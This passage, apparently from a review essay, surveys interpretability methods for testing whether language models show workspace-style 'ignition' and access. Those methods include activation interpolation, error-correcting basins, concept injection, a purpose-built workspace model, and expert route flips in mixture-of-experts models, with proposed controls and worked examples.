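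*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal to validate consciousness tests on clear cases first and then extend them one population at a time. A test's error rates apply to the population in which researchers measured them, and they get worse as the new population becomes less similar. Even so, a test that transfers badly may carry enough information to justify a modest change of opinion.

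Koch, like Browning and Veit, is concerned with felt experience, which nobody can observe from outside. Access is easier to check because it consists in what a system can do with a content. Researchers could test whether the model can name the concept, draw an inference from it and act on it in an unrelated task when the readout is high. If the results agreed across such tasks, they would support interpreting the two states in terms of access. If the readouts split just as clearly for contents the model can't use, the two-state verdict would still describe the distribution correctly, but it wouldn't be evidence of access.

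## Interventions on activations and on built-in workspaces

Interventions can supply part of the evidence for access that a finding of two states does not provide. If researchers change a piece of content inside a model and the answer changes to match, as in the J-space swaps, later processing must use that content.

Interventions also let researchers control the strength of a signal inside the model. Two clues in a text may differ in strength for reasons nobody controls, but an experimenter who adds a vector at a given layer knows exactly how much of it they added. Van Vugt and colleagues gained similar control when they bypassed the monkeys' eyes and sent electrical pulses into V1. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can even force the choice of expert. However, an intervention may create an activation that no text would produce, and the model may respond to it differently from how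 it processes ordinary text.

### Moving from one activation to another

In interpolation, researchers record the activation h_A that text A produces at some layer and position, and the activation h_B that text B produces there. They run the model on text A, replace the activation with a mixture, and let the remaining layers continue:

h(α) = (1 − α)h_A + αh_B

Plotting the model's output against α then gives a dose-response curve.

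In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mixed activations this way in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They intervened after the first layer, at the last token, using 50 values of α. They then measured the distance between the final layer's vector and its value for pure A, divided by the same distance at α = 1.

One pair of texts described a house at the end of a street and ended in "was very" or "was in". The output barely changed at first, jumped, and then barely changed again. For another pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes have little effect on the output, and that similar texts tend to share a region.

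They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the borders. They also measured the steepest slope of each curve separately, so that differences in where the jump occurred wouldn't blur the result. When they mixed activations after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a jump, as one would expect if each remaining layer sharpens the difference a little.

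In the smallest model, moving between two texts typically crossed one border, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, so a border isn't a single component switching on or off.

### Error correction and attracting basins

One explanation for the flat stretches is that models correct errors. Many researchers think a language model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features overlap slightly and interfere with each other. To compute with them, a model would need to suppress small, accidental components while preserving real ones.

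Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this idea in six models. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction by varying angles, without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a cut-off. All six models resisted small rotations, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named the Gemma family as an exception to their own results.

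If a model responded only to the overall size of a change, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions would pass the cut-off at the same angle as either direction alone. For directions that represent concepts such as gender or wealth, the mixture needed a larger angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the difference with an exponent p, which is 2 if the model favours no direction. The sine of the angle for the equal mixture is larger by a factor of

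2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The measured p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. A p of 2.3 makes this factor about 1.05, so concept directions differ only slightly from random ones. Because of the cut-off, this measure describes how easily a model leaves a flat stretch, not how suddenly it does so.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the borders by moving along a circle through two activations and measuring how fast the output changed per degree of rotation. The output changed slowly around activations from real text, with a barrier between each two where it changed fast. Artificial activations with the same average and covariance as the real ones usually shared one slow region with no barrier. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996,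 where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers call the slow regions attracting basins and used them to steer a model from English to Chinese. They added a vector to the activation at each token, choosing its strength so that the activation landed in the slowest part of the Chinese basin. On types of text they had not used for tuning, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. This modest gain is evidence that the basins affect what the model writes.

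### What the flat stretches leave out

Flat stretches with sharp borders resemble ignition in several ways. The output hardly responds to a small dose, changes abruptly over a narrow range and then stays nearly constant. Later layers also move intermediate activations towards familiar ones, much as feedback moves the self-exciting unit towards one of its resting states.

But a basin in this sense is only a region of activation space that a few layers compress. It doesn't require two stable states under the same input, which a single dense forward pass can't have.

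The flat stretches also provide little evidence about broadcasting. Finlayson and colleagues found basins even when they removed the preceding text and left only a marker for the start of the sequence. They attribute the effect mainly to the MLP blocks, which work on one position at a time and can sort an activation into a category without making it available anywhere else.

The regions aren't specific to reportable contents. The choice between "very" and "in" changes which word is likely to come next, but neither is a natural candidate for something a model has in mind. Interpolation also has the same limitation as the blended countries, in that both ends of the scale contain a content.

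### Injecting a concept

Concept injection provides a dose that starts at zero. Lindsey introduced the method in 2025 to study whether models can notice changes to their own activations. Researchers subtract the activations for neutral prompts from those for prompts about a concept, which gives a vector v. They then add it to the residual stream, as in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026):

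h′ = h + cv

Here c is the injection strength. The researchers ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), injection strengths of 2 and 4 most often produced successful reports, though the best strength varied by concept. At high strengths, the concept took over the model's answers instead of becoming something the model could report on. Some models also claimed to detect a thought when the researchers had injected nothing.

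The scoring can also change the shape of the curve. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* calculates detection rates only from coherent answers, including coherent denials, and coherence declines as injection strength rises. Suppose a weak injection leaves 80 of 100 answers coherent and 20 of those report a thought, while a strong one leaves 10 coherent and 5 of those do. The detection rate doubles from 25% to 50%, even though detections fall from 20 to 5. Excluding incoherent answers is sensible for studying introspection, but it makes the curve unsuitable for testing ignition.

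A more basic worry is that injection may push the model towards answering "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Godet, who found a similar shift on control questions that the model normally answers "no". Godet later found that a model still detected injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers, so the bias doesn't explain every success.

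*Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces the direct influence of the injection by removing it before the question. Only the vectors stored from the earlier conversation can then carry the concept forward. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might access such vectors, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Without any explanatory document, injection had a negligible effect on the answers. The effect of a stored concept on the report thus depended on the prompt, so a failure to report the concept doesn't show that it was absent.

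The 39.9% is an average over nine concepts, so it could come from a few concepts that the model detects almost every time or from many that it detects occasionally.

Researchers could use the same injections to test ignition by measuring internal activity instead. They would raise c in small steps for one concept in one text and record the concept's J-lens score. They would have to measure the score at layers after the injection, because at the injection layer the concept's component grows in proportion to c by construction. Injecting directly into the workspace layers could also bypass the process that controls entry.

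### Looking for hysteresis in a conversation

Hysteresis would be better evidence of two stable states than steep borders or sudden reports, and the natural place to look for it is across a growing text. An experimenter could add clues about an unnamed concept one at a time and record when the model switches to that concept, then weaken the evidence step by step and record when the model switches back.

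The result depends on how researchers weaken the evidence. If they delete the last clue, the text is identical to an earlier one, so the model must switch back at the same point where it first switched. If they add clues against the concept instead, the earlier clues stay in the text and the model can attend to them again at every step. A delay in switching back may then reflect how the model weighs old and new evidence rather than a self-sustaining internal state.

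Suppose a graded system adds 1 for each clue supporting the concept, subtracts a weight w for each clue opposing it, and switches when the total crosses 4. The experimenter gives it eight supporting clues and then adds opposing ones.

| Weight w of an opposing clue | Switches on at | Opposing clues needed to switch off | Supporting minus opposing clues at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
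| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

With a weight of 0.5, the system appears to switch on at a balance of four clues and off at zero, which looks like hysteresis. With a weight of 2, the gap between these two points has the opposite sign. In all three cases, the total alone determines the state. The experimenter needs to estimate the weights separately, for example by presenting the same clues in many different orders, and check whether a gap remains after accounting for them. The estimate must allow for each clue's position, because a model may give recent clues more weight.

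The model's own answers create a similar problem. Finlayson and colleagues asked a model why the sky is blue and moved the activation of only the first token of its reply into a basin associated with refusal. The model refused to answer, and the later tokens also tended to fall into refusal basins. Ordinary next-word prediction could explain this persistence, because the opening words of the refusal were now part of the text the model was continuing. The result therefore need not reflect a state that sustains itself after a brief stimulus.

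An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the clues the same, varying only the model's earlier answers, and then blocking attention to those answers. If the gap disappears, it depends on rereading the answers; otherwise, it must depend on something else in the stored vectors.

A stricter version would remove the clues from the model's stored vectors but keep the vectors of the neutral words that followed them. Those words would be the same in every condition, but the model would have processed them with different clues in its context. Any remaining effect of history would have to come from activations rather than readable text. Such an effect would establish memory, but the experimenter would still need to find two switching points to show that the memory has two stable states.

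### Whether a workspace does the work

It is difficult to read a state's behaviour from a pretrained model, partly because information can take so many routes through the model. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) instead built a small language model, AFGW, in which they control every route. Of its four modules, one reads facts about who holds an object, another reads facts about where people are, and the other two have no memory.

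AFGW runs four rounds for each word of its answer. In each round, the modules write packets of information, a softmax assigns each packet a weight, and all modules receive the weighted mixture. Modules can exchange information only through this broadcast. The output depends on the workspace only through the module that answers the question.

To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine facts from both memories. Cutting the channel makes the model fail, but the failure doesn't show which module works out the answer. The first module may send the name of the person who holds the ball, which the second looks up in its own memory. He and Wu call this recombination. If the first module can read both kinds of fact, it may instead send the finished answer for the second to repeat, which they call relay. Only recombination matches the kind of use that workspace theory describes.

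They solve this by transplanting a packet from another input, chosen so that each possibility predicts a different answer. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the transplanted packet has no effect on the receiving module, the output is "room". If the module copies the other input's answer, the output is "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the packet and retrieves his location from its own memory, the output is "hospital".

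The protocol has four levels of proof.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need the channel? | Set all broadcasts to zero | Accuracy fell by 69–78 points on questions that need both memories and by at most 2.3 points on others |
| Does the receiver use the content? | Transplant a packet | The recombined answer appeared in 97.2% of cases, against 0.4% without a transplant |
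| How does the content act? | Restore the receiver's original memory queries, or install only the changed ones | Each gave the predicted answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases |
| Can several receivers use it? | Transplant one packet that three receivers read | All three gave recombined answers in 84% of episodes, against 3% without a transplant |

The third level identifies the mechanism: the transplanted packet changes which person the receiver looks up. Undoing that change restores the original answer even though the transplanted packet is still in the broadcast, and making only that change produces the new answer without the packet. The fourth level comes from a separate version of the model.

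He and Wu checked the transplant on networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They also trained two versions of AFGW that differed only in their training data. Both versions answered nearly every question but failed without the channel. An ordinary transplant with two possible answers gave the same result for both, but the transplant with three possible answers showed that one relayed and the other recombined.

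In another model, one module could read every fact. The model had competition and a broadcast to all modules, but replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 answers. A model can therefore have the architecture of a workspace without using the workspace, which weakens assessments that rely on architecture alone.

### A second route can hide the workspace

The result of ablating the broadcast depends on what replaces it. He and Wu compared setting the broadcast to zero, replacing it with an average, and replacing it with the broadcast from another, randomly chosen input. In AFGW models trained on less data, all three gave similar results. These models answered 332 to 404 of 512 questions correctly when intact and 108 to 140 after ablation.

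The methods gave different results once the researchers added a second connection between the two memory modules. During training, the researchers set the workspace to zero on half of the examples, so the models learned to work without it.

| Intervention on the workspace | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero: correct answers lost, of 512 | 22 | 6 |
| Replace with another input's broadcast: correct answers lost, of 512 | 96 | 84 |
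| Transplant a packet: additional recombined answers | 76 | 134 |
| Add noise of the same size: additional recombined answers | 3 | 2 |

The transplants show that both models use the workspace, although setting it to zero would suggest that it hardly matters. The models had learned to compensate for an empty workspace, but not for one with misleading content. Pretrained transformers have many alternative routes, so a small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that a representation is unimportant.

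He and Wu also ran a version of the transplant on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model named an object's owner and later looked up that person's code in a table. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The researchers knew in advance which token carried the name, and this is harder to know for a candidate workspace such as the J-space.

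These results establish use but not all-or-none entry, which He and Wu leave to future work. In one control that bears on the question, they varied the weight of the transplanted packet in the broadcast. A weight of 0.01 produced 1–3% of the full effect, 0.3 produced 46–60%, and 0.97 produced all of it. The effect is measured as a share of cases, so it may rise gradually even if each case switches abruptly at its own weight.

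In a second, more informative control, He and Wu fixed all weights at one fifth, so no packet could win the competition. These models still answered almost as accurately and recombined transplanted content. Receivers can therefore use content from a shared channel even if it has not first excluded competing content.

### Removing part or all of a workspace

Researchers can also control the capacity of a built-in workspace. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small agents to move around a grid, remember two cues and report them at different times. Their workspace had four slots, and the cues could influence the reports only through it. Phua trained 20 copies and then removed slots.

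The agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with four slots, 28.1% with two and 0% with none. In five copies of the agent, Phua also trained a decoder to read a cue from internal activity while the agent wasn't allowed to report. Unlike the agents' reports, the decoder did equally well with one to four slots and failed only with none.

Phua describes the combination of gradual decline and sudden collapse as consistent with ignition, but the support is weak because Phua varied the size of the workspace rather than the strength of the content entering it. The cues had no other route, so removing every slot was bound to eliminate access, whether entry was graded or all-or-none.

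The sudden collapse of the decoder's score is also hard to interpret, because the score was at its ceiling at every capacity above zero. Phua subtracted the score for shuffled labels, about 0.5, from a raw score that can't exceed 1. The highest possible difference is therefore about 0.5, and the decoder reached 0.51. A large loss of signal could go unnoticed. For two normal distributions, halving the distance between their means from eight standard deviations to four lowers the raw score only from 1.000 to 0.998.

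The decline from 99.5% to 28.1% also doesn't show that access to each cue was graded, because an average can fall gradually as more episodes lose a cue completely. When the slots are full, new input overwrites the first slot. In a test with distracting inputs, a cue's signal was equally strong on entry with four slots and with two, but it disappeared sooner with two.

Phua also measured how sharply total workspace activity rose. This "ignition sharpness" was about 0.15 with four slots, 0.06 with two and 0 with none. The uncertainty intervals for four and two slots overlap, and the 0 was guaranteed because a workspace without slots can't have any activity. Even a sharp rise could come from an ordinary memory buffer, which stores a new item in a single step.

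Phua acknowledges that the agents have no competition for entry and that the results don't establish a continuous process with a threshold. A closer test of ignition would keep all four slots and vary the strength of the cue written into one of them. If the agent only stored and read that value, its internal signal would grow in proportion to the cue's strength, even if its reports switched abruptly.

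## Route flips in mixture-of-experts models

All of a dense transformer's operations are continuous, so its activations can change steeply but not jump. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny change in the input can lift one expert's score above another's, and the model then replaces one sub-network with another, with no intermediate state. One might therefore treat this route flip as the moment when a content enters the workspace.

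Nobody appears to have proposed this probe in published work or to have run it. The closest plan is van Rooyen's *The Cross-Substrate Access Assay* (2026), a study he has not yet run. He would vary the number of clues about an unnamed concept and measure the effect with a linear decoder and a projection onto J-lens directions, but he would not record which experts the model chooses. The arguments for and against route flips therefore rely on how routing works and on experiments that changed routes for other purposes.

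### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, many parallel experts replace the single MLP block. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes the standard router in current open models. It multiplies the token's vector x by a learned table W and adds a learned offset b, which gives one score per expert:

s = Wx + b

The router keeps the set S of the k highest-scoring experts. Only these experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs E_i(x) using softmax weights computed within the set:

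g_i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all j in S)

output = sum of g_i E_i(x) over all i in S

Suppose three experts have scores of 2.00, 1.00 and 0.98, and k is 2. The router selects the first two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the third score rises by 0.04 to 1.02, the third expert replaces the second and supplies 27% of the mixture. Lowering the third score from 0.98 to −5 would have had no effect, because neither the output nor the score of an unselected expert contributes to the mixture.

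The jump comes from the cut-off at k, not the softmax. If all three experts always ran, the same change of 0.04 would raise the third expert's share only from 20.9% to 21.5%.

Two facts limit the size of a jump. When a gradual change causes a flip, the two experts that trade places are the lowest-scoring one inside the set and the highest-scoring one outside it. The expert that leaves therefore has the smallest weight in the set, which can't exceed 1/k. In a model that uses eight experts per token, a single flip replaces at most 12.5% of the mixture. The jump in the layer's output is also

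g (E_new − E_old)

where g is the weight that changes hands. If the two experts would have produced the same output, the flip changes nothing.

### What makes flips attractive as a probe

Each expert is either in the route or not, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a cut-off to mark entry. Instead, scores the model learned in training determine which experts run. In this respect, a route flip is a better marker of entry than counting a J-space token as present when it ranks in the top 25.

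Researchers can also intervene on routes more cleanly than on most internal states. They can record every routing choice in one run and impose those choices on another, or hold them fixed while the input changes. An imposed route still uses trained experts, so it is less artificial than an arbitrary activation vector.

Continuity gives another reason to record routes. If all routes and their weights are held fixed, the rest of the pass is continuous, as in a dense model, so any true jump in a readout must come from at least one flip. If the readout still jumps after the experimenter repeatedly halves the interval around a sharp switch, the experimenter can use the recorded routes to find where the jump began.

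### A choice that is discrete by construction

The main objection is that top-k selection would produce flips in any model, with or without a workspace. Even a model with random weights must choose k experts, and its choice changes abruptly when two scores cross. The selection rule makes the outcome categorical, just as sampling an answer gives "yes" or "no" even when the evidence is evenly split.

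A flip also leaves out the most important information, which is how the margin between experts changes. Let the margin m be the lowest score among the chosen experts minus the highest score among the rest. The route flips when m passes zero. The table compares a margin that falls steadily, m = 0.5 − α, with one that follows a steep logistic curve.

| Dose α | Steady margin | Switching margin | Expert chosen in both cases |
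|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.49 | Old |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Old |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.40 | New |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | −0.49 | New |

The routes are identical, although only the second model has anything like a switch in the router's input state. An experimenter can't tell the two models apart from the routes alone, but can do so from the margins, which are continuous numbers.

The output may or may not jump when the set of chosen experts changes, depending on the formula that turns scores into weights. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) examines alternatives to softmax that can give an expert a weight of exactly zero. In one of them, sparsemax, two experts whose scores differ by g receive weights of (1 + g)/2 and (1 − g)/2 until g reaches 1, when the weaker expert drops out. Its weight has fallen smoothly to zero by then, so the output doesn't jump when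 the set changes.

Another formula, 1.5-entmax, drops the weaker expert only when the gap reaches 2. The router trained with it learned gaps that rarely came close to 2, and it used a single expert in just 0.05% of cases. A router trained with softmax produced gaps of at least 2 in 7.8% of cases. How often a set of experts changes size therefore depends on both the formula and the scores the router learned under it, and neither is related to access.

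### How easily routes change

Flips are common, which makes them a weaker sign of entry. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured router margins in OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two open models that use eight experts per token. The median margin was only 0.047 to 0.078, and 62–79% of choices had a margin below 0.1. Compressing the models to 4 bits per number changed the set of chosen experts at 40–57% of combinations of layer and position.

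With margins this thin, a flip somewhere in the model is close to certain. If each of 48 layers had an independent 5% chance of flipping when the dose rises by one step, at least one layer would flip in 91% of steps. Some flips may not reflect an intended change in the scores, because the routers used numbers rounded coarsely enough to produce exact ties.

Most changes in routing come from changes in the router's input vectors. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models made by merging the weights of several specialised models. Across three model families and two merging methods, 26.5–54.3% of expert sets differed between a specialised model and the merged one. To separate the effect of the router from that of its input, they ran the specialised model's router on the merged model's vectors, and the merged model's router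 on the specialised model's vectors.

In 77.7–96.9% of the changed routes, changing the input altered the expert set but changing the router's parameters didn't. The reverse was true in at most 1.8%. A flip is therefore mainly a sign that the residual stream has changed. This attribution is local, though, because flips in earlier layers may have caused the change in the input.

The residual stream at each token contains information from the preceding text, so the same word can go to different experts in different contexts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) tests how much of that context the routes reveal. Its classifiers identify which behaviour a model is showing in a stretch of reasoning. Classifiers using router features scored 0.709, compared with 0.624 for those using the vectors of the input words and 0.566 for those using word frequencies. Opening phrases such as "Wait" don't explain the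 result, because the router-based classifiers still scored 0.677 after the researchers dropped the first five tokens of each stretch.

Routes thus track something broader than the current word. But combining router features from nine layers gave 0.731, slightly below the 0.743 from the best single layer of the residual stream, as expected given that the router computes its scores from that stream. Researchers who want to read what a model is doing can measure the residual stream directly, and routes give them a coarser version of the same signal.

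### What a flip changes

A flip could still matter for its effects. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, measured these effects in OLMoE by rounding attention's stored vectors for earlier tokens to 4 bits. The router kept its normal precision, but the rounding altered its inputs. Gu then used four runs to test every combination of clean or rounded computation with routes imposed from the clean or rounded run. Each imposed route set both the experts and their weights.

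The experiment measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In one of Gu's runs, the loss rose above its level in the fully clean condition by these amounts, in nats per token.

| | Clean routes | Routes from the rounded run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean computation | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Rounded computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

With rounded computation, the changed routes added 0.0175 to the damage, or 23% of the total. This share averaged 31% over five repetitions. The same routes did only about half as much harm when the rest of the computation was clean, so the effects of rounding and changed routes aren't additive. An experiment that forces routes in only one of these conditions would miss this interaction.

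The modest total combines larger effects in both directions. In a second model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful route changes added 0.204 nats and helpful ones removed 0.182. The margin predicted whether a flip would occur, with a score of 0.772, where 0.5 is chance. It didn't predict whether a flip that occurred would be harmful (0.490), and more complex predictors built from router statistics did no better.

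Over half of the route-related damage in OLMoE fell on tokens whose set of experts had changed only in earlier layers. Gu recovered 8.9% of that damage by restoring the clean routes only at tokens where the changed routes did harm, and 8.4% by restoring them at an equal number of random tokens. The value of a route at one token evidently depends on the routes at others. These are pilot results. When Gu replaced simulated rounding with real 4-bit storage, the estimated share was 19%, with an interval that included zero.

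Felicio used a different measure, the share of changes in the model's most likely next token that disappeared when the routers received the scores from the uncompressed run. This share was 7–15% at 4 bits and 48–66% at 8 bits, even though 8-bit compression disturbs the model less. One likely explanation is that smooth effects shrink in proportion to the disturbance, while the jumps caused by route flips point in random directions and partly cancel, so a quarter as many flips still produce about half the combined effect. Exact ties may also explain part of the difference.

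Different sets of experts can also produce similar results. Wang and colleagues compared the expert mixtures that the old and new routes produced from the same vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two mixtures had an average similarity of 0.896–0.976, even though the experts that left had little in common with those that entered. Even the most similar pair of leaving and entering experts averaged only 0.041–0.096.

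Overlap between the routes explains only part of the similarity. If eight equally weighted experts had outputs of equal length at right angles to one another, replacing one of them would leave a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. But random alternative routes with the same overlap and weights scored 0.112–0.147 lower than the real ones.

When Wang and colleagues restored the original routes in merged models, they found no reliable gain on the tasks they tested. But their method can detect damage when routing causes it. Replaying the correct routes recovered 12.5–14.8 percentage points of accuracy after they shuffled the router scores in four of OLMoE's 16 layers, and 26.6–32.8 points after they shuffled all 16. The results for a single layer were inconsistent. Shuffling is much harsher than a natural flip, but the comparison suggests looking for many flips at once rather than one.

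### Raising the evidence from nothing

A useful experiment would therefore treat routes as one measurement among several. Its dose should increase continuously from zero, like the contrast of an image or the strength of an injected concept vector. Varying the number of clues in ordinary text would check the result on natural inputs. Researchers would record router scores at a later position where every run has the same token, such as a comma, and where the next word doesn't have to name the content. They would run the routers at high precision to avoid ties.

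For each layer, they would find the dose at which the route changes by repeatedly halving the interval around it, and record the margin on both sides. The margins distinguish two kinds of flip. At the first layer to flip, nothing upstream has jumped, so the margin must pass continuously through zero. At a later layer, the margin may jump, for example from 0.3 to −0.3, at the same dose where an earlier route flipped. In that case, the earlier flip caused the later one.

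Every content needs matched control perturbations. A random vector of the same length isn't enough on its own, because models resist changes along random and meaningful directions differently. The experiment should also inject unrelated concepts and add changes that affect processing without needing the J-space. Anthropic lists fluent speech and correct grammar among the abilities that don't involve it, so one such control could be a vector that changes a noun from singular to plural, if it moves the residual stream as far and starts from similar margins. If the plural vector produces as many flips as a reportable concept, and they are as well coordinated, the flips aren't specific to access.

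### Crossing the input with the route

The next step uses Gu's four-run design but varies evidence instead of rounding. Researchers would choose one dose just below the switch and one just above it, record the routes at both, and run each input with each set of routes. The doses must be far enough apart for the input to have a measurable effect of its own, because with fixed routes that effect shrinks to zero as the doses get closer together. The table shows possible values of a readout between 0 and 1 under three accounts.

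| Account | Low input, low route | Low input, high route | High input, low route | High input, high route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The route follows the content | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The route produces the switch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The switch needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the flip only indicates a change in the residual stream. In the second, the experts themselves supply the content, which would be odd for a workspace that is supposed to receive content from elsewhere. The third case fits ignition best, because evidence has to be present and the routes have to amplify it. This pattern doesn't establish ignition by itself, since an ordinary circuit that combines two inputs would produce the same results.

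Researchers who impose a route have to say exactly what they hold fixed. They can impose only the experts and let the model recompute the weights, or impose both. They can also replay a stored list of routes or let the routers respond to the altered states. Wang and colleagues point out that these interventions test different things, because each can lead to different states in later layers. To check whether any change of experts would have the same effect, researchers should compare the high routes with random routes that match them in number of experts, overlap and weights.

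### Whether one flip sets off others

Flips at the same dose in many layers would look more like ignition than a single flip would, but they can coincide for a trivial reason. All routers take input from the same residual stream, so if several have the same threshold for the same quantity, they will flip together even though no layer influences another.

Flips are self-amplifying only if each one strengthens the content and so helps to flip the next router. Suppose ten successive layers flip when the content's strength exceeds 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95. If flips don't add strength, a dose of 0.51 flips one layer and a dose of 0.73 flips five, so the number of flipped layers rises steadily with the dose. Now suppose each flip adds 0.06 to the strength that the next layer receives.

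| Dose | Intervention | Layers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | None | 0 |
| 0.51 | None | 10 |
| 0.51 | Hold the first layer's route | 0 |
| 0.495 | Force the first layer to flip | 10 |
| 0.48 | Force the first layer to flip | 1 |

The layers still have different thresholds, but near a dose of 0.50 either none of them flips or all of them do. Holding a single route fixed prevents the cascade. Forcing that route to flip starts the cascade only if the evidence is already close to the threshold. At 0.48, the forced flip raises the strength to 0.54, just below the second layer's threshold, so no more layers flip.

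This resembles the contrast that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) draw between a subliminal stimulus, whose activity soon dies away, and one exactly at threshold, which may or may not trigger ignition. The cascade would reproduce ignition's self-amplification without a loop, but a single pass still wouldn't be bistable.

Coordination also has to be measured against a fair baseline, because an early flip changes the input to every later layer, so later flips will cluster somewhat even under a random perturbation. Researchers would need to test whether layers flip at more similar doses for the reportable content than for its matched controls, and whether holding an early route fixed spreads those doses out again. They would also have to run the complete analysis on simulated graded and two-state data, since differences between concepts could lead to wrong conclusions here too.

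### From routes to report

Like any two-state result, a cascade is evidence of access only if the rest of the model can use the content. Researchers could test whether, after the neutral position where the routes changed, the model can report the content, draw inferences from it and use it to make choices. If the content has entered a workspace, all three abilities should appear at about the same dose. Restoring the old routes should then remove all three, while leaving the model able to write fluently about something else.

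The routes must come from positions before the question, because at the answer position many routers could flip together simply because the answer changed.

Researchers also have to decide which experts to examine. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) links expert routing to a set of internal directions, called J64, that serve as a readout of a model's reasoning state. It ranks each expert by how far its output would move the readout compared with the current mixture:

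a_e = (w_e(h) − sum of p_j w_j(h)) · d

Here w_e(h) is what expert e would add at the current state h, p_j are the weights of the experts now in use, and d is the chosen direction. The paper edits the two highest-ranked experts in each of 12 layers. It also distinguishes three easily confused properties of an expert: whether it helps predict the readout, whether it often runs together with certain other experts, and whether it changes the readout.

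The third property is the relevant one for ignition. An expert that runs often can predict a J-lens score well without affecting it. Grouping experts that run together could help researchers define coordinated flips in advance, instead of searching all possible combinations until one fits. In one case in *Beyond the Trace*, all three experts chosen for editing in layer 12 fell into the same group of nine, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

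Van Rooyen's plan suggests two further requirements. First, the preference for two states would also have to appear in a second readout, one that separates the target concept from a paired control concept. Second, the size of the effect of swapping the target's representation should depend on which state the statistical model assigned the trial to. For routes, the same transplanted content at the same dose would have to change the answer more after the cascade than before it. The transplant with three possible answers from He and Wu could show whether later layers combine the content with other information or merely repeat it.

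### Models without flips as controls

A dense model trained on similar data is the simplest comparison. If its J-lens readout switches just as sharply with the dose, the switch doesn't depend on routing. But two separately trained models differ in many ways, so a difference in sharpness could have causes other than routing.

*Large Decision Models* (2026) removes the cut-off from a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which normally uses eight of the 256 selectable experts in each layer. Raising k to 256 at inference makes each layer a continuous mixture of all its experts without changing the trained parameters. No route can flip because every expert is always included.

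The model was not trained to run this way, and it is less accurate when it does. On a validation suite, a set of questions used during development, it answered 71.1% correctly when every token used all 256 experts, compared with 80.8% when only the last position did. If a switch disappears when every token uses all the experts, the reason might be that the model works less well. Applying the change only at the position under study would reduce accuracy less, but earlier tokens could still carry the effects of their own flips.

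A third control is to hold the recorded routes fixed throughout the sweep. This keeps the usual number of experts and removes every jump, but it ties the model to routes that suit one dose better than others. Running the sweep once with routes recorded at a low dose and once with routes recorded at a high dose would show how much this matters. Each control has a different weakness, so a switch that disappears under all of them would be hard to explain without route flips.

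### Results for and against ignition

The result most favourable to ignition would combine a switch in the content with a cascade of route flips. As the dose rises from zero, the J-lens score and the router margins would change little, then move to a new level over a narrow range of doses. The routes would flip closer together than they do with equally strong controls. Near the threshold, keeping one early route from flipping would stop the other flips and prevent report, inference and use, while forcing it to flip would cause all of these. Forcing it well below the threshold would have only a local effect.

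If margins shrank steadily, routes flipped at widely separated doses, and the J-lens score rose with each flip, that would count against ignition for that content. So would reports that became more accurate as more routes changed. Each flip would still be all-or-none, but the content would arrive in small steps, which would approximate a smooth curve if there were enough layers.

If a sharp switch persists when the routes are held fixed, it is compatible with ignition, but routing plays no part in producing it. The flips would then be a by-product of a change that can be seen in more detail in the residual stream. If coordinated flips also occur for grammatical changes, that would suggest a general property of the network, such as differences becoming sharper with depth.

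Finding no route flips would be the least informative outcome. Routing determines only which experts process a token at its own position, while attention carries information between positions. A content could therefore spread through attention heads and become available for report while every token keeps the same experts. Route flips could not then be used to detect that content, but it could still have entered a workspace suddenly.
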